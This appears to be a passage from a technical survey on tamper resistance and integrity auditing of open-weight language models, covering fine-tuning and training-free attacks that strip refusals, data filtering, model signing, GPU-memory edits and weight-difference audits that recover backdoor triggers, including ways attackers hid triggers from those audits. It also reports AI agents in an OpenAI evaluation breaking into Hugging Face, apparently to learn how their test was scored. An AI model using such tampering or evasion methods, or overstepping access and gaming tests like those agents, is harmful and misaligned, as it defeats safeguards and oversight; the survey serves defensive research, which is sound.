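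Sanyal, Ray and Mandal try to make the simulated attacks used in training more realistic with AntiDote, in which a second network learns to produce malicious LoRA adapters suited to the model's current state. This lets the developer train against stronger attacks, but only ones that use LoRA adapters.

### One test for many defences

TamperBench lets researchers compare models and defences under the same attacks. Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and searched 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its MMLU-Pro score. Without this condition, the search sometimes produced a model that complied with everything but was of little use. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

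Every model, including five that other teams had already fitted with defences, reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most damaging attack was a form of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines harmful fine-tuning with the kind of prompt people use to trick a model. It gave the highest score on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA, so an attacker would lose little by choosing the simplest method. Attacks that used other languages or writing styles averaged 0.76. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the safeguards somewhat, so an honest user can weaken them by accident.

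The team also applied seven defences themselves to three models. None withstood all the attacks while leaving the model's abilities intact. TAR reduced the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but had no effect on the other two models. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, and attacks still restored most of the harmfulness.

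The defences did better against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples in the data. After some tuning, a defence called Booster lowered the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, neither Booster nor a version of TAR kept the score below 0.82 on any model. The weak attack is a reasonable model of a careless user, or of a customer who tries to get a few harmful examples past a company's fine-tuning service, but someone with a copy of the weights has no reason to limit the attack in this way.

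These results cover refusals, mostly in models small enough for one GPU. The few tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave no sign that larger models are harder to alter.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If fine-tuning takes little compute because the model still has the knowledge, a developer could try to keep that knowledge out from the start. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with the biology covered by WMDP. They used a language model to extract 6,178 specialist terms from scientific papers, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. The strict version of the filter removed all of the flagged documents, about 8% of all pretraining documents. In a gentler version, a small classifier screened the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless.

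The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. On a version of the biology test that does not show the answer choices together, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the strictly filtered one scored 24.4%, no better than guessing. Their average scores on general tests were almost the same, at 56.1% and 55.5%.

The researchers then attacked the filtered models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology that had been filtered out. The models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as those with the best earlier defences. The test favoured the attacker, because the fine-tuning data included papers on which the exam's questions were based. In another test, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, but did not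 restore filtered knowledge.

This is the best published result for tamper resistance in a language model, but it has a large gap. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a paper's abstract, the models could answer questions about it well. A model that can search the web might therefore find what its developer left out of its training data. Circuit breaking helped, but every combination of defences failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

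Filtering also seems to work against only some kinds of harm. A detailed fact about a virus appears in few documents, so a developer may be able to remove them all. Rudeness and willingness to obey don't depend on any particular fact. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered for general harmfulness did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Computer security is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list whether filtering can separate what attackers need from what defenders need as an open question, so it's far from clear that filtering would help with a model like GLM-5.3.

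Later work has also cast some doubt on how far the result extends. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model. The UK AI Security Institute studied models that work with proteins instead of language. Its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering removed the intended abilities and left others intact, but that this effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

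### Tampering without any training

The number of fine-tuning steps an attack takes is a poor measure of safety if the attacker does not need to fine-tune. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, makes this objection to most research on tamper resistance. Someone who runs a model on their own computer controls the text it receives and can interfere with its internal signals as it runs. Both methods cost much less than training, and neither requires changing the weights.

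The study tried both approaches on three models: Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary model; SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, which had safety material in its pretraining; and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a "self-destructive" safeguard, which is meant to ruin the model's general abilities if anyone fine-tunes it on harmful data. Safeguards built to resist fine-tuning remained brittle, and the rate of harmful answers rose substantially. The models were small, but a self-destructive safeguard is weak against these attacks at any model size, because it responds to fine-tuning and the attacks involve none.

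*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports similar results for TAR and a self-destructive method. Attacks that involve no training raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case. This doesn't contradict the findings of TAR's inventors, who had said that they were defending only against fine-tuning, but it means that a developer cannot judge how hard a model is to misuse by the number of fine-tuning steps it withstands. The study also describes a defence that includes one of these training-free attacks in the safety training, and reports that it reduced the success of both that attack and fine-tuning.

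Pretraining again affects how much of a model's safety survives tampering. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) compared ten models before and after the researchers suppressed their refusal signal. Models with only refusal training were the most fragile. Those whose developers had also filtered, rewritten and labelled the pretraining text kept some of their safety.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends that developers test all these forms of tampering before release, because testing only the finished, well-behaved model reveals little about what people will be able to do with it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues (2025) showed that such tests are useful even for models whose weights stay private, because the success of tampering attacks helped predict the success of prompt-based attacks that the testers had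 not tried, and tended to give a cautious estimate of it. They also reversed the effects of leading methods for removing knowledge within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security, then compared it with other models. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the altered model still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level for biology. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Such tests show the developer what a successful attacker would gain while there is still time to withhold the weights, but they do not make the model harder to alter. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) recommends releasing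 models in stages because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### What each side pays

TAR requires far more computation from the developer than a typical attack requires from the attacker. The main experiments used 750 rounds of training against simulated attacks of 64 steps. Simulating one attack per round would take 48,000 steps, nearly a hundred times as many as each 500-step attack in the test. The developer only has to do this training once, but it also makes the model less capable.

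O'Brien and colleagues calculate that filtering added only 0.83% to the arithmetic operations needed for training. Filtering may have added a larger share to the cost of renting processors. It used 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $8,600 for filtering and $47,000 for training. The fine-tuning attack took 17 hours on two H200s, a slightly newer processor. At the same price, its 34 GPU-hours would cost about $100.

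The developer therefore spent about 85 times as much on the filter as the attacker spent on computing. But the attacker's $100 did not fully restore the missing knowledge, while someone who removes refusals gets access to all of the model's knowledge. Continuing for ten times as long would cost the attacker about $1,000, so the cost of computing is unlikely to stop him.

Data may be a bigger obstacle, because the attacker has to supply what the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on their datasets and test questions, and suggest that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. If so, the attacker would spend several times what it cost to run the filter.

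The ratio may not stay so favourable to the developer. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from the WMDP collection, so a developer starting from nothing would face much the same data costs as the attacker. The collection consists of published papers, and most of the work is in choosing them. An attacker who obtains an existing collection pays only for the computing, as the researchers did in their own test. Dangerous information may be much harder to collect than these harmless substitutes, but nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

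A safeguard also can't raise an attacker's costs above the cost of training a similar model without it, which was about $47,000 for the model in *Deep Ignorance*. If another developer has already released an equally capable model without the safeguard, the attacker can download that one.

Casper and colleagues accept that anyone with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make doing so burdensome enough. Even a modest burden should deter some people, because many who might misuse a model have no training in machine learning and may give up if the usual tool fails or damages the model. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes removing refusals from the largest models as uncertain and liable to degrade them. It also found almost no guardrails on open models whose refusals someone had already removed. People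 deterred from removing refusals themselves can often download such a model instead.

Capable AI assistants weaken the deterrent further. TamperBench already automated its search through 40 combinations of settings, and an agent like the backdoor-planting ones described in the previous section could run a similar search for someone who doesn't understand the settings. This mainly removes the need for skill. The attacker still has to pay for processors and, if the developer filtered the training data, find the missing material. An assistant could help search and sort published papers, but it is less clear that it could replace an expert who knows which papers are correct and what they leave out.

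## When does a checksum or signature settle the question?

A publisher can make it easy for anyone to recognise an unaltered copy of a released model, though it can't stop people from altering their own copies. An auditor who has an authentic digest of the original file can detect a change to even one weight without a GPU, test prompts or any understanding of the model.

### Eight minutes against 2²⁵⁶ attempts

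The hash function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest for a file of any length. It processes the file in 64-byte blocks and mixes each block with the result so far, so changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the digest. The auditor relies on second-preimage resistance, which means that it is infeasible to find a different file with the same digest as a given file. No one has proved that SHA-256 has this property, so confidence in it rests on many years of failed attacks.

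Suppose a checkpoint takes up one terabyte, enough for 500 billion weights at 2 bytes each, and the auditor's computer hashes 2 gigabytes a second. The check takes

10¹² ÷ (2 × 10⁹) = 500 seconds,

or a little over eight minutes. On a processor core that rents for five cents an hour, that costs less than a cent.

A tamperer who wants an altered file to pass has to keep varying it until its digest matches the original's. Each attempt has one chance in 2²⁵⁶ of matching, so he should expect to need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or 10⁷⁷. In 2025, all the machines mining Bitcoin together computed roughly 10²¹ SHA-256 hashes a second. At that rate the search would take more than 10⁴⁸ years. In 2005, the cryptographers John Kelsey and Bruce Schneier published a shortcut for very long files. For a terabyte file, it would reduce the number of attempts to about 2²²³, which would still take more than 10³⁸ years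 at the same rate.

A dishonest publisher has an easier task if he wants to show auditors a clean file and send users a backdoored one with the same digest, because he can vary both files until a clean version and a backdoored version match. This takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 11 billion years at the Bitcoin network's hash rate.

The auditor's eight minutes depend on a fast disk and a processor with built-in instructions for SHA-256. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At 4 bytes per weight, the slowest run processed about a quarter of a gigabyte a second. At that rate, checking a terabyte would take over an hour but still cost only a few cents.

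### Authenticating the digest

Hugging Face displays a SHA-256 digest for each large file it hosts, which lets users check that a download arrived intact. But anyone who can replace the file on the hub can usually replace the displayed digest too. The digest on the PoisonGPT page would have matched the edited weights.

A digital signature solves most of this problem. The publisher creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and distributes the public one. A signing program uses the private key and the digest to produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the public key. An intruder who controls the hub can still replace the file and the digest, but cannot produce a valid signature for the new file without the private key. Users still have to get the publisher's public key by a trustworthy route, but they can use it for every model the publisher signs with that pair.

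A model release usually contains several files, and an attacker may prefer to change one that holds no weights, as in the chat-template attacks that Düzgün found. The common standard, published in June 2025 by an industry body called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), therefore covers the whole release. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature over a list of all the files and their digests. The signature sits in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage their models.

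Publishers who sign only the weights lose much of this protection. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack through templates and other auxiliary files, which people often change after the publisher has signed the weights. Signing the entire release and checking it each time the model runs would have prevented the attack, but according to the study, this is rare on open model hubs.

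Many publishers would rather not guard a private key for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, lets them sign with an existing online account instead. As Gan and Ghodsi explain, it ties each signature to the account's identity and records it in a public log, which a publisher can search for signatures that someone else made in its name. The person checking the model has to state which identity should have signed it, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. This matters in a case like PoisonGPT, where the fake publisher "EleuterAI" could have validly signed its model under its own name. The check would have failed only for users who correctly typed "EleutherAI" as the expected signer.

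### How many publishers sign

Some large companies now sign models routinely. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that the foundation's partners also built the standard into Kaggle, Google's data-science site. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, approved its guidance, *Signing ML Artifacts*, in September 2025.

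The party that signs a model may not be the one that developed it. NVIDIA, for example, illustrates its "Signed" badge with a catalogue page for Meta's Llama 3.1. A valid signature from NVIDIA shows that the file is the one NVIDIA published. To establish that the weights are also the ones Meta released, a user has to trust NVIDIA's handling of them or compare them with a digest from Meta.

Adoption beyond these companies is harder to measure. Hugging Face stores models in Git repositories, where publishers can sign each commit (a recorded change to the repository). *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits in a large collection of public code. Sigstore and similar certificates accounted for only 0.02% of the signed commits. These figures cover software in general, so they are weak evidence of how many models are signed. The rate for models could easily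 be lower, since many uploaders are hobbyists.

Signing takes little more than one pass through the file, so computation is unlikely to be the main obstacle to signing models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which included Hugging Face, found that requiring signatures increased their number and that dedicated tools improved their quality. Model publishers now have such tools. A hub that required signatures could probably raise the number a good deal, but would still have to make sure that users check them.

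### Copies that should differ from the original

Many people who run open models on their own computers use a quantised copy, often in GGUF, a file format for compressed models. The copy has a different digest from the original, so the publisher's signature does not cover it. The redistributor can sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest redistributor could also produce a valid signature for a backdoored copy.

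An auditor can verify a converted copy by repeating the conversion from the publisher's weights and comparing digests. Rounding each weight takes far less computing than training, but the auditor must know exactly how the redistributor made the copy. Liu and Tsai looked for that information in 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. For 148 of them, an auditor could at least obtain the source weights and any calibration data. The version of the conversion software was listed on only 19 model pages, and the full build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, was on none. By Liu and Tsai's strict standard, an auditor could therefore verify none of the 198.

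The missing details matter because of rounding. Some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice. This can change the last digit of a result and cause the conversion program to use a different scale for a whole block of weights. Two honest people can therefore convert the same model and get files with different digests.

Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce files from four repositories whose pages gave the software version, source weights and other inputs. They could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from this information alone. After they supplied the right compiler setting and, for some models, the exact precision used for each matrix, seven of eight compressed files were bit-for-bit identical on ordinary PC processors. They also found a single compiler setting that gave the same output on every platform they tested and made the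 model's predictions only 0.06% worse on a standard measure. The obstacle is mostly poor record-keeping, which redistributors could fix with very little effort. Debian, a free operating system, has already done something similar for software, and over 96% of its packages come out identical in rebuilding tests.

If an exact match is impossible, the auditor has to allow for legitimate differences, which can hide tampering. In Liu and Tsai's experiments, someone could change up to about 0.2% of the weights by one rounding step each before the statistical tests could distinguish the tampering from ordinary variation. The tests also missed a targeted edit to the model's table of word representations. Tanveer's backdoor in Phi-2 changed only 0.0002% of the weights. Those changes were not limited to one rounding step, so a test for unusually large differences might catch them. Still, these results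 suggest that an approximate match is much weaker evidence than an identical digest.

Even an identical digest shows only that the redistributor converted the original faithfully. It would not expose original weights designed to misbehave only after conversion.

### Proving which training run produced the weights

A fine-tuned copy also needs a new digest, and to reproduce it the auditor has to repeat the training. Repeating the ten-cent run described earlier would cost little, but retraining a 13-billion-parameter model from scratch would cost another $42,000. Even then, the digests may not match, because GPUs often add numbers in a different order from one run to the next and so produce slightly different weights.

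Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a cheaper method in *Proof-of-Learning*. The trainer saves the model's state at regular intervals and records which data was used between saves. The auditor then repeats the training for some of the intervals and compares the results with the saved states. Checking 1% of the $42,000 run would cost $420. However, the saved states require a lot of storage. At 14 bytes per weight for the weights and the optimiser's running records, each saved state of a 13-billion-parameter model takes up 182 gigabytes, and a thousand take up 182 terabytes.

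Partial checks can miss brief tampering. If the trainer falsified one interval in a thousand, an auditor who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of choosing it. Jia and colleagues instead suggest checking the intervals with the largest weight changes, which helps against crude forgeries but less against a small edit. The auditor must also tolerate small rounding differences. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) exploited this tolerance in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* to produce false records that passed the check and took far less computation than the training they were supposed to document.

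Zero-knowledge proofs of training avoid the need for tolerance. The trainer produces a proof that a stated computation led from committed data to the final weights, and the auditor can check the proof without seeing the data. The arithmetic has to be exact, so the trainer usually replaces floating-point numbers with fixed-size integers.

This requires very little computation from the auditor but a great deal from the trainer. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million weights, using 16 images. The auditor could check the finished proof in 130 milliseconds, however many steps it covered. A GPU can carry out such a training step in perhaps five milliseconds, so the proof took roughly 180,000 times as long as the training. *zkDL*, by Sun, Bai and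 colleagues (2023), took under a second per step for a simpler network of the same size. If the step itself takes a millisecond, the proof still takes up to a thousand times as long as the training. At that ratio, proving the $42,000 run would cost about $42 million, assuming the method worked at that size at all.

A proof of training rules out an edit after the last step, but it can't show that the training data was harmless. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. The proof would still be valid if documents like these were part of the declared data. A malicious trainer could therefore plant a backdoor and prove every step of the run, just as he could sign the resulting model. The auditor would have to find the poison in the data or the backdoor in the finished model.

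### Changes after the model has loaded

A digest describes a file at the moment of hashing. The model runs from a copy in the computer's memory, usually on a GPU, and someone can change that copy without touching the file. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) demonstrates this with a small language model. A malicious software library made a rank-one edit in GPU memory that changed the model's answer to a question, while the checkpoint on disk stayed the same. Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells a product for detecting such changes. Their attack requires malicious code already running alongside the model, and an attacker with that access could also change the model's answers without altering its weights.

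*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that an attacker can sometimes change a model without permission to write to its memory. One program disturbed memory that another program was using on the same GPU, and flipping a single bit cut an image model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. A user would quickly notice this kind of sabotage. A precise backdoor would have been much harder to plant this way, because the researchers produced only eight bit flips on the card they tested, while an earlier backdoor designed for bit flips, by Rakin, He and Fan, needed 84 specific ones in a small image model.

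Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit. Turning it on used 6.25% of the memory and slowed models by up to 10% on the Nvidia A6000 tested in *GPUHammer*. Many newer data-centre GPUs have error correction built in. Error correction doesn't stop a malicious library from changing the weights, because the hardware processes the library's edit as an ordinary instruction to store new numbers.

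Repeated hashing can catch both kinds of change. Gan and Ghodsi's program computes digests directly in GPU memory, and its fastest version was usually between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on the main processor. At the highest ratio, hashing GPT2-XL would take about a tenth of a second instead of 26 seconds. An 8-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per weight uses about two and a half times as much memory, so each check would take about a quarter of a second. Running one every minute would use 0.4% of the GPU's time.

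An attacker could evade the check by making and reversing a change between checks, and code with enough access could interfere with the hashing program. Gan and Ghodsi designed their system to detect tampering that happens before the model loads, and assumed that the computer doing the check was secure. They suggest relaxing that assumption with secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that other software cannot alter.

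### What users could check after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents from a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which put the integrity of its hosted models in question. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July.

In its disclosure on 16 July, Hugging Face said it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. For the public models it hosts, it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. That finding is reassuring because the company had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, but successfully comparing every model with an authentic digest would provide stronger evidence.

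According to Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's fuller account of 27 July, the agents had obtained write permissions, but the company found no unauthorised commit, workflow change, container image or package that shipped through its software supply chain. It also found no evidence that the agents had written to a database from the machines it examined. These findings mainly concern the company's own software and systems, and they don't amount to a check of the millions of models in its public repositories.

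METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) did not address the question either. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined what the agents did and why, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security compromise. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored. Altering public models would not obviously have helped them do that. This evidence about motive makes tampering less likely, but the investigation did not examine the models.

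Anyone with a digest from before 11 July, or a signature made by a publisher who kept the private key outside Hugging Face, could have checked in minutes whether a particular model had been tampered with. Users with neither had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens, the credentials that programs use in place of a password. An intruder with a publisher's token could upload an altered model under the publisher's name, even after losing access to Hugging Face's systems. The hub would record the upload as a normal update and display a digest that matched the altered file. A user who required the publisher's signature would reject the file, unless the intruder had also stolen the signing key.

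## What does an audit cost when the auditor has the original model?

Suppose someone uploads a fine-tuned version of an open model and describes it as better at legal documents. Any fine-tuning changes the model's digest, and the auditor can't repeat the training without the data, which the uploader may not share. The auditor therefore has to examine how the weights changed and decide whether the change is as innocent as the uploader says.

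An auditor with a trusted copy of the original model can find in seconds which weights changed, but finding out what the change does is harder. Computing for the published methods costs roughly a few dollars to a few hundred dollars, but researchers have tested most of them on small models and on backdoors whose makers were not trying to avoid detection.

### What the weight difference shows

For each matrix, the weight difference is

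ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

An auditor who has the original model can check for tampering by subtracting its weights from those of the model being audited. Each checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, so a computer that reads 2 gigabytes a second needs 16 seconds to load both. The subtraction takes less time than the loading.

The simplest summary of ΔW is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which measures how far training moved the matrix but not the purpose of the change. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found that a clean fine-tune moved a small model's weights by only about 0.1% of their norm.

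Singular values describe the shape of the change. Any matrix ΔW equals a sum of rank-one edits:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u and v has length 1, so the singular values σ₁, σ₂, σ₃, … give the sizes of the edits, from largest to smallest. A ROME edit has one nonzero singular value, apart from rounding error. A rank-16 LoRA adapter has at most sixteen. Fine-tuning all the weights usually produces hundreds or thousands, most of them small.

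The auditor can also identify words connected to the largest edits. Comparing v with the model's internal representation of each token shows which words might trigger the change. Multiplying u by the model's last matrix, which turns internal numbers into a score for every token, shows which words the change makes more likely. Researchers call this projection onto the vocabulary.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) examined the output side of adapters that made a model write "HACKED" in response to a trigger. They listed the twenty tokens that the largest edit promoted most, and assigned rank 21 when the payload wasn't on the list. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, a piece of the payload appeared at rank 4.75 on average. When 1% were poisoned, the average was 20.35, so the payload was usually missing. A backdoor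 that adds subtle flaws to computer code would be even harder to detect this way, because it has no single word to look for.

### Tracing an edited fact

If one matrix has changed and its difference from the original has a single large singular value, someone has almost certainly used an editing method like ROME, because ordinary training rarely produces such a change. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef et al., 2025) shows how this property can identify the edited layer, and uses the edited matrix to identify the relation, which is the kind of fact that changed, such as a person's nationality. The edit adds a multiple of the same vector, vᵀ, to every row of the matrix. This can make the rows more alike, which an auditor could look for even without the original.

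An auditor with the original model can also work out whom or what the edit concerns. ROME starts from k, the layer's internal representation of the subject, and adjusts it to disturb other facts as little as possible, using a matrix C that describes how the layer's inputs normally vary. This makes vᵀ proportional to kᵀC⁻¹.

*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) describes how to use this relationship. Multiplying vᵀ by C recovers the direction of k. The auditor can estimate C by running ordinary text through the original model, then compute k for each subject on a list of candidates, with one short run per candidate, and pick the closest match. For PoisonGPT, the list would have to include the moon landing. The paper presents the technique as an attack because it can expose what a publisher edited.

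If nothing else in the matrix has changed, the auditor can reverse the edit without any analysis by copying the original matrix back. If a genuine fine-tune also changed the matrix, the auditor can subtract only the rank-one term σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ and keep the fine-tune's changes.

A tamperer could fine-tune the model as well, to give the edit some cover. The edit may still stand out. Liu and colleagues' rank-one edit of SmolLM3-3B altered the norm of the matrix by about half a percent, several times as much as Khilar's clean fine-tunes moved theirs. If ΔW combined an edit of 0.5% with a diffuse fine-tune of 0.1%, the edit would account for

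0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 0.1²) = 96%

of the squared norm. The two figures come from different models, and heavier fine-tuning would provide more cover, so this is only a rough guide.

An auditor can also ask the model about a fact and judge from its output whether someone has edited that fact. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) tested classifiers that make this judgment on GPT2-XL and on GPT-J, the model used for PoisonGPT. Giving the classifier only the ten highest output probabilities, instead of a thousand, changed its combined accuracy score by less than five points in 19 of 20 comparisons. The check therefore needs little information about each fact, but the auditor still has to choose which facts to ask about.

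### Recovering a trigger without running the suspect

Backdoors planted by fine-tuning rarely leave such a clear trace. In November 2026, Khilar, an independent researcher, tested whether an auditor could still read the trigger from the weights.

Khilar fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities. Some questions included a wrong suggestion, for instance that the capital of Peru is Quito, and the models learned to give the right answer anyway. For one backdoored model, an eighth of the training examples began with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and taught the model to agree with the user. Models like this one answered about 88% of ordinary questions correctly but accepted nearly every wrong suggestion that followed the trigger phrase.

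The model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, and it splits the trigger into four of them: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. If training taught the model to react to "ledger", the early matrices that process this token should have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens. Khilar therefore gives each token k a score,

s(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

where x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches a given layer. The score is the size of what the change adds to the layer's output for that token. To get x(k), the auditor runs the original model on every token in five short contexts, which took under 15 minutes on one GPU. The suspect never runs, so the audit cannot set off anything harmful.

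Ranking the tokens by s(k) does not work. When Khilar scored two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model, the two sets of scores correlated at +0.78. Fine-tuning tends to push a model in the same few directions whatever the data, and some tokens get high scores every time.

The solution is to measure what is normal for each token. Khilar takes five clean fine-tunes and compares them in pairs, which gives ten sets of scores and, for each token, an average μ(k) and a standard deviation d(k). Khilar then compares the suspect with a sixth clean fine-tune and computes

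z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) ÷ d(k)

Suppose "the" scores 9 in the suspect, and its clean scores average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z is 0.4, which is unremarkable. If "ledger" scores only 3, but its clean scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10.

Khilar does this for two groups of matrices in each of five early layers, keeps each token's highest z, and reports the top-ranked token that has at least three letters and no other characters. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, that token was "ledger". An auditor could then guess and test the rest of the phrase.

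Khilar finalized the scoring formula before inventing the triggers for the main test. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 backdoored models, eight made from SmolLM2-360M and six from GPT-2-medium. These models shared only six trigger phrases, each used in two or three training runs, so they provide weaker evidence than 14 models with different triggers would. In a separate comparison, Khilar recovered all three triggers with the baseline and none without it.

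The clean fine-tunes did not have to be trained on the same task as the suspect, so an auditor can reuse them for every suspect made from the same base model. For an 8-billion-parameter model, six fine-tunes at $1 each would cost $6. Running the original model on each of the 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, in five contexts of about five tokens each, would take roughly two minutes on an H100.

But nobody has shown that the method works on a model that large. The largest model in the test had 0.5 billion parameters. The method recovered that model's triggers too, but Khilar left it out of the count of 14 because it had learned the task poorly. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Khilar tried only the raw scores, and the trigger's best token ranked between 370th and 666th.

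Clean models also have a top-ranked token, so having one is not enough to indicate a backdoor. Khilar therefore set a threshold at the highest z found in clean models that had not contributed to the baseline. Every backdoored model exceeded it, but so did two of six other clean models, both trained with smaller steps than the baseline models. Rescaling each weight difference to a standard size removed both false alarms. With only six clean models tested, however, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 39%. A high rate would mean many false alarms on Hugging Face, which had over 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B alone by July 2025, according to *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025).

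Finding the trigger does not show how the backdoor works. When Khilar reset every weight in the examined layers to its original value, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. Another round of fine-tuning on clean data left the success rate at 99%. Deleting the recovered token from users' prompts cut the average success rate to 5% across six trigger phrases.

### Attackers who know the method

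Khilar also tested whether an attacker could hide the trigger. With some of the examined layers left unchanged, Khilar still recovered the trigger from 12 of 14 models. Disguising those layers as normally trained ones reduced recovery only slightly, to 10 of 12.

Recovery fell to 0 of 16 when the attacker kept the backdoor out of every layer the auditor examines and made those layers look ordinary. One version of this attack destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models, but another left it fully working in all eight.

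An attacker who trained the model to keep the auditor's score low also reduced recovery to zero. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 88%. Khilar tried this with only two trigger phrases, but it succeeded with both at all four strengths tested.

In all eight of these last models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one group of matrices, but other tokens had higher scores in other groups. An auditor who listed the top candidate from each of the ten groups would therefore have a better chance of seeing it. Khilar did not measure how many false leads such a list would give on clean models. An attacker who expected the longer list could presumably train against that too.

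Choosing which layers to check by how much they had changed made the audit worse, because an attacker can control how much each layer changes. Attackers defeated two rules of this kind, and a third withstood the attacks by a margin of 4%. Khilar concludes that the auditor's choice of where to look should depend as little as possible on the suspect model's weights. But if the layers are fixed in advance, an attacker who knows the choice can put the backdoor elsewhere, as the result of 0 of 16 shows.

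### Screening LoRA adapters

Many people share a fine-tune as a LoRA adapter, which users add to the original model. An adapter is already a weight difference, so the auditor does not have to subtract the original weights.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reduce each adapter to 20 numbers, five for each of four attention matrices, which control how a model combines information from different words. The five are the largest singular value, the norm, two measures of how much the largest singular values dominate, and a measure of how extreme the individual entries are. They expect a backdoor to concentrate the change in a few directions, because it links one trigger to one response. They then train a simple classifier to detect backdoors from combinations of the 20 numbers.

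The detector classified all 100 test adapters correctly for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Training it required 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per model. Producing those 500 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter model would cost about $19 in computing if each were trained on a million tokens.

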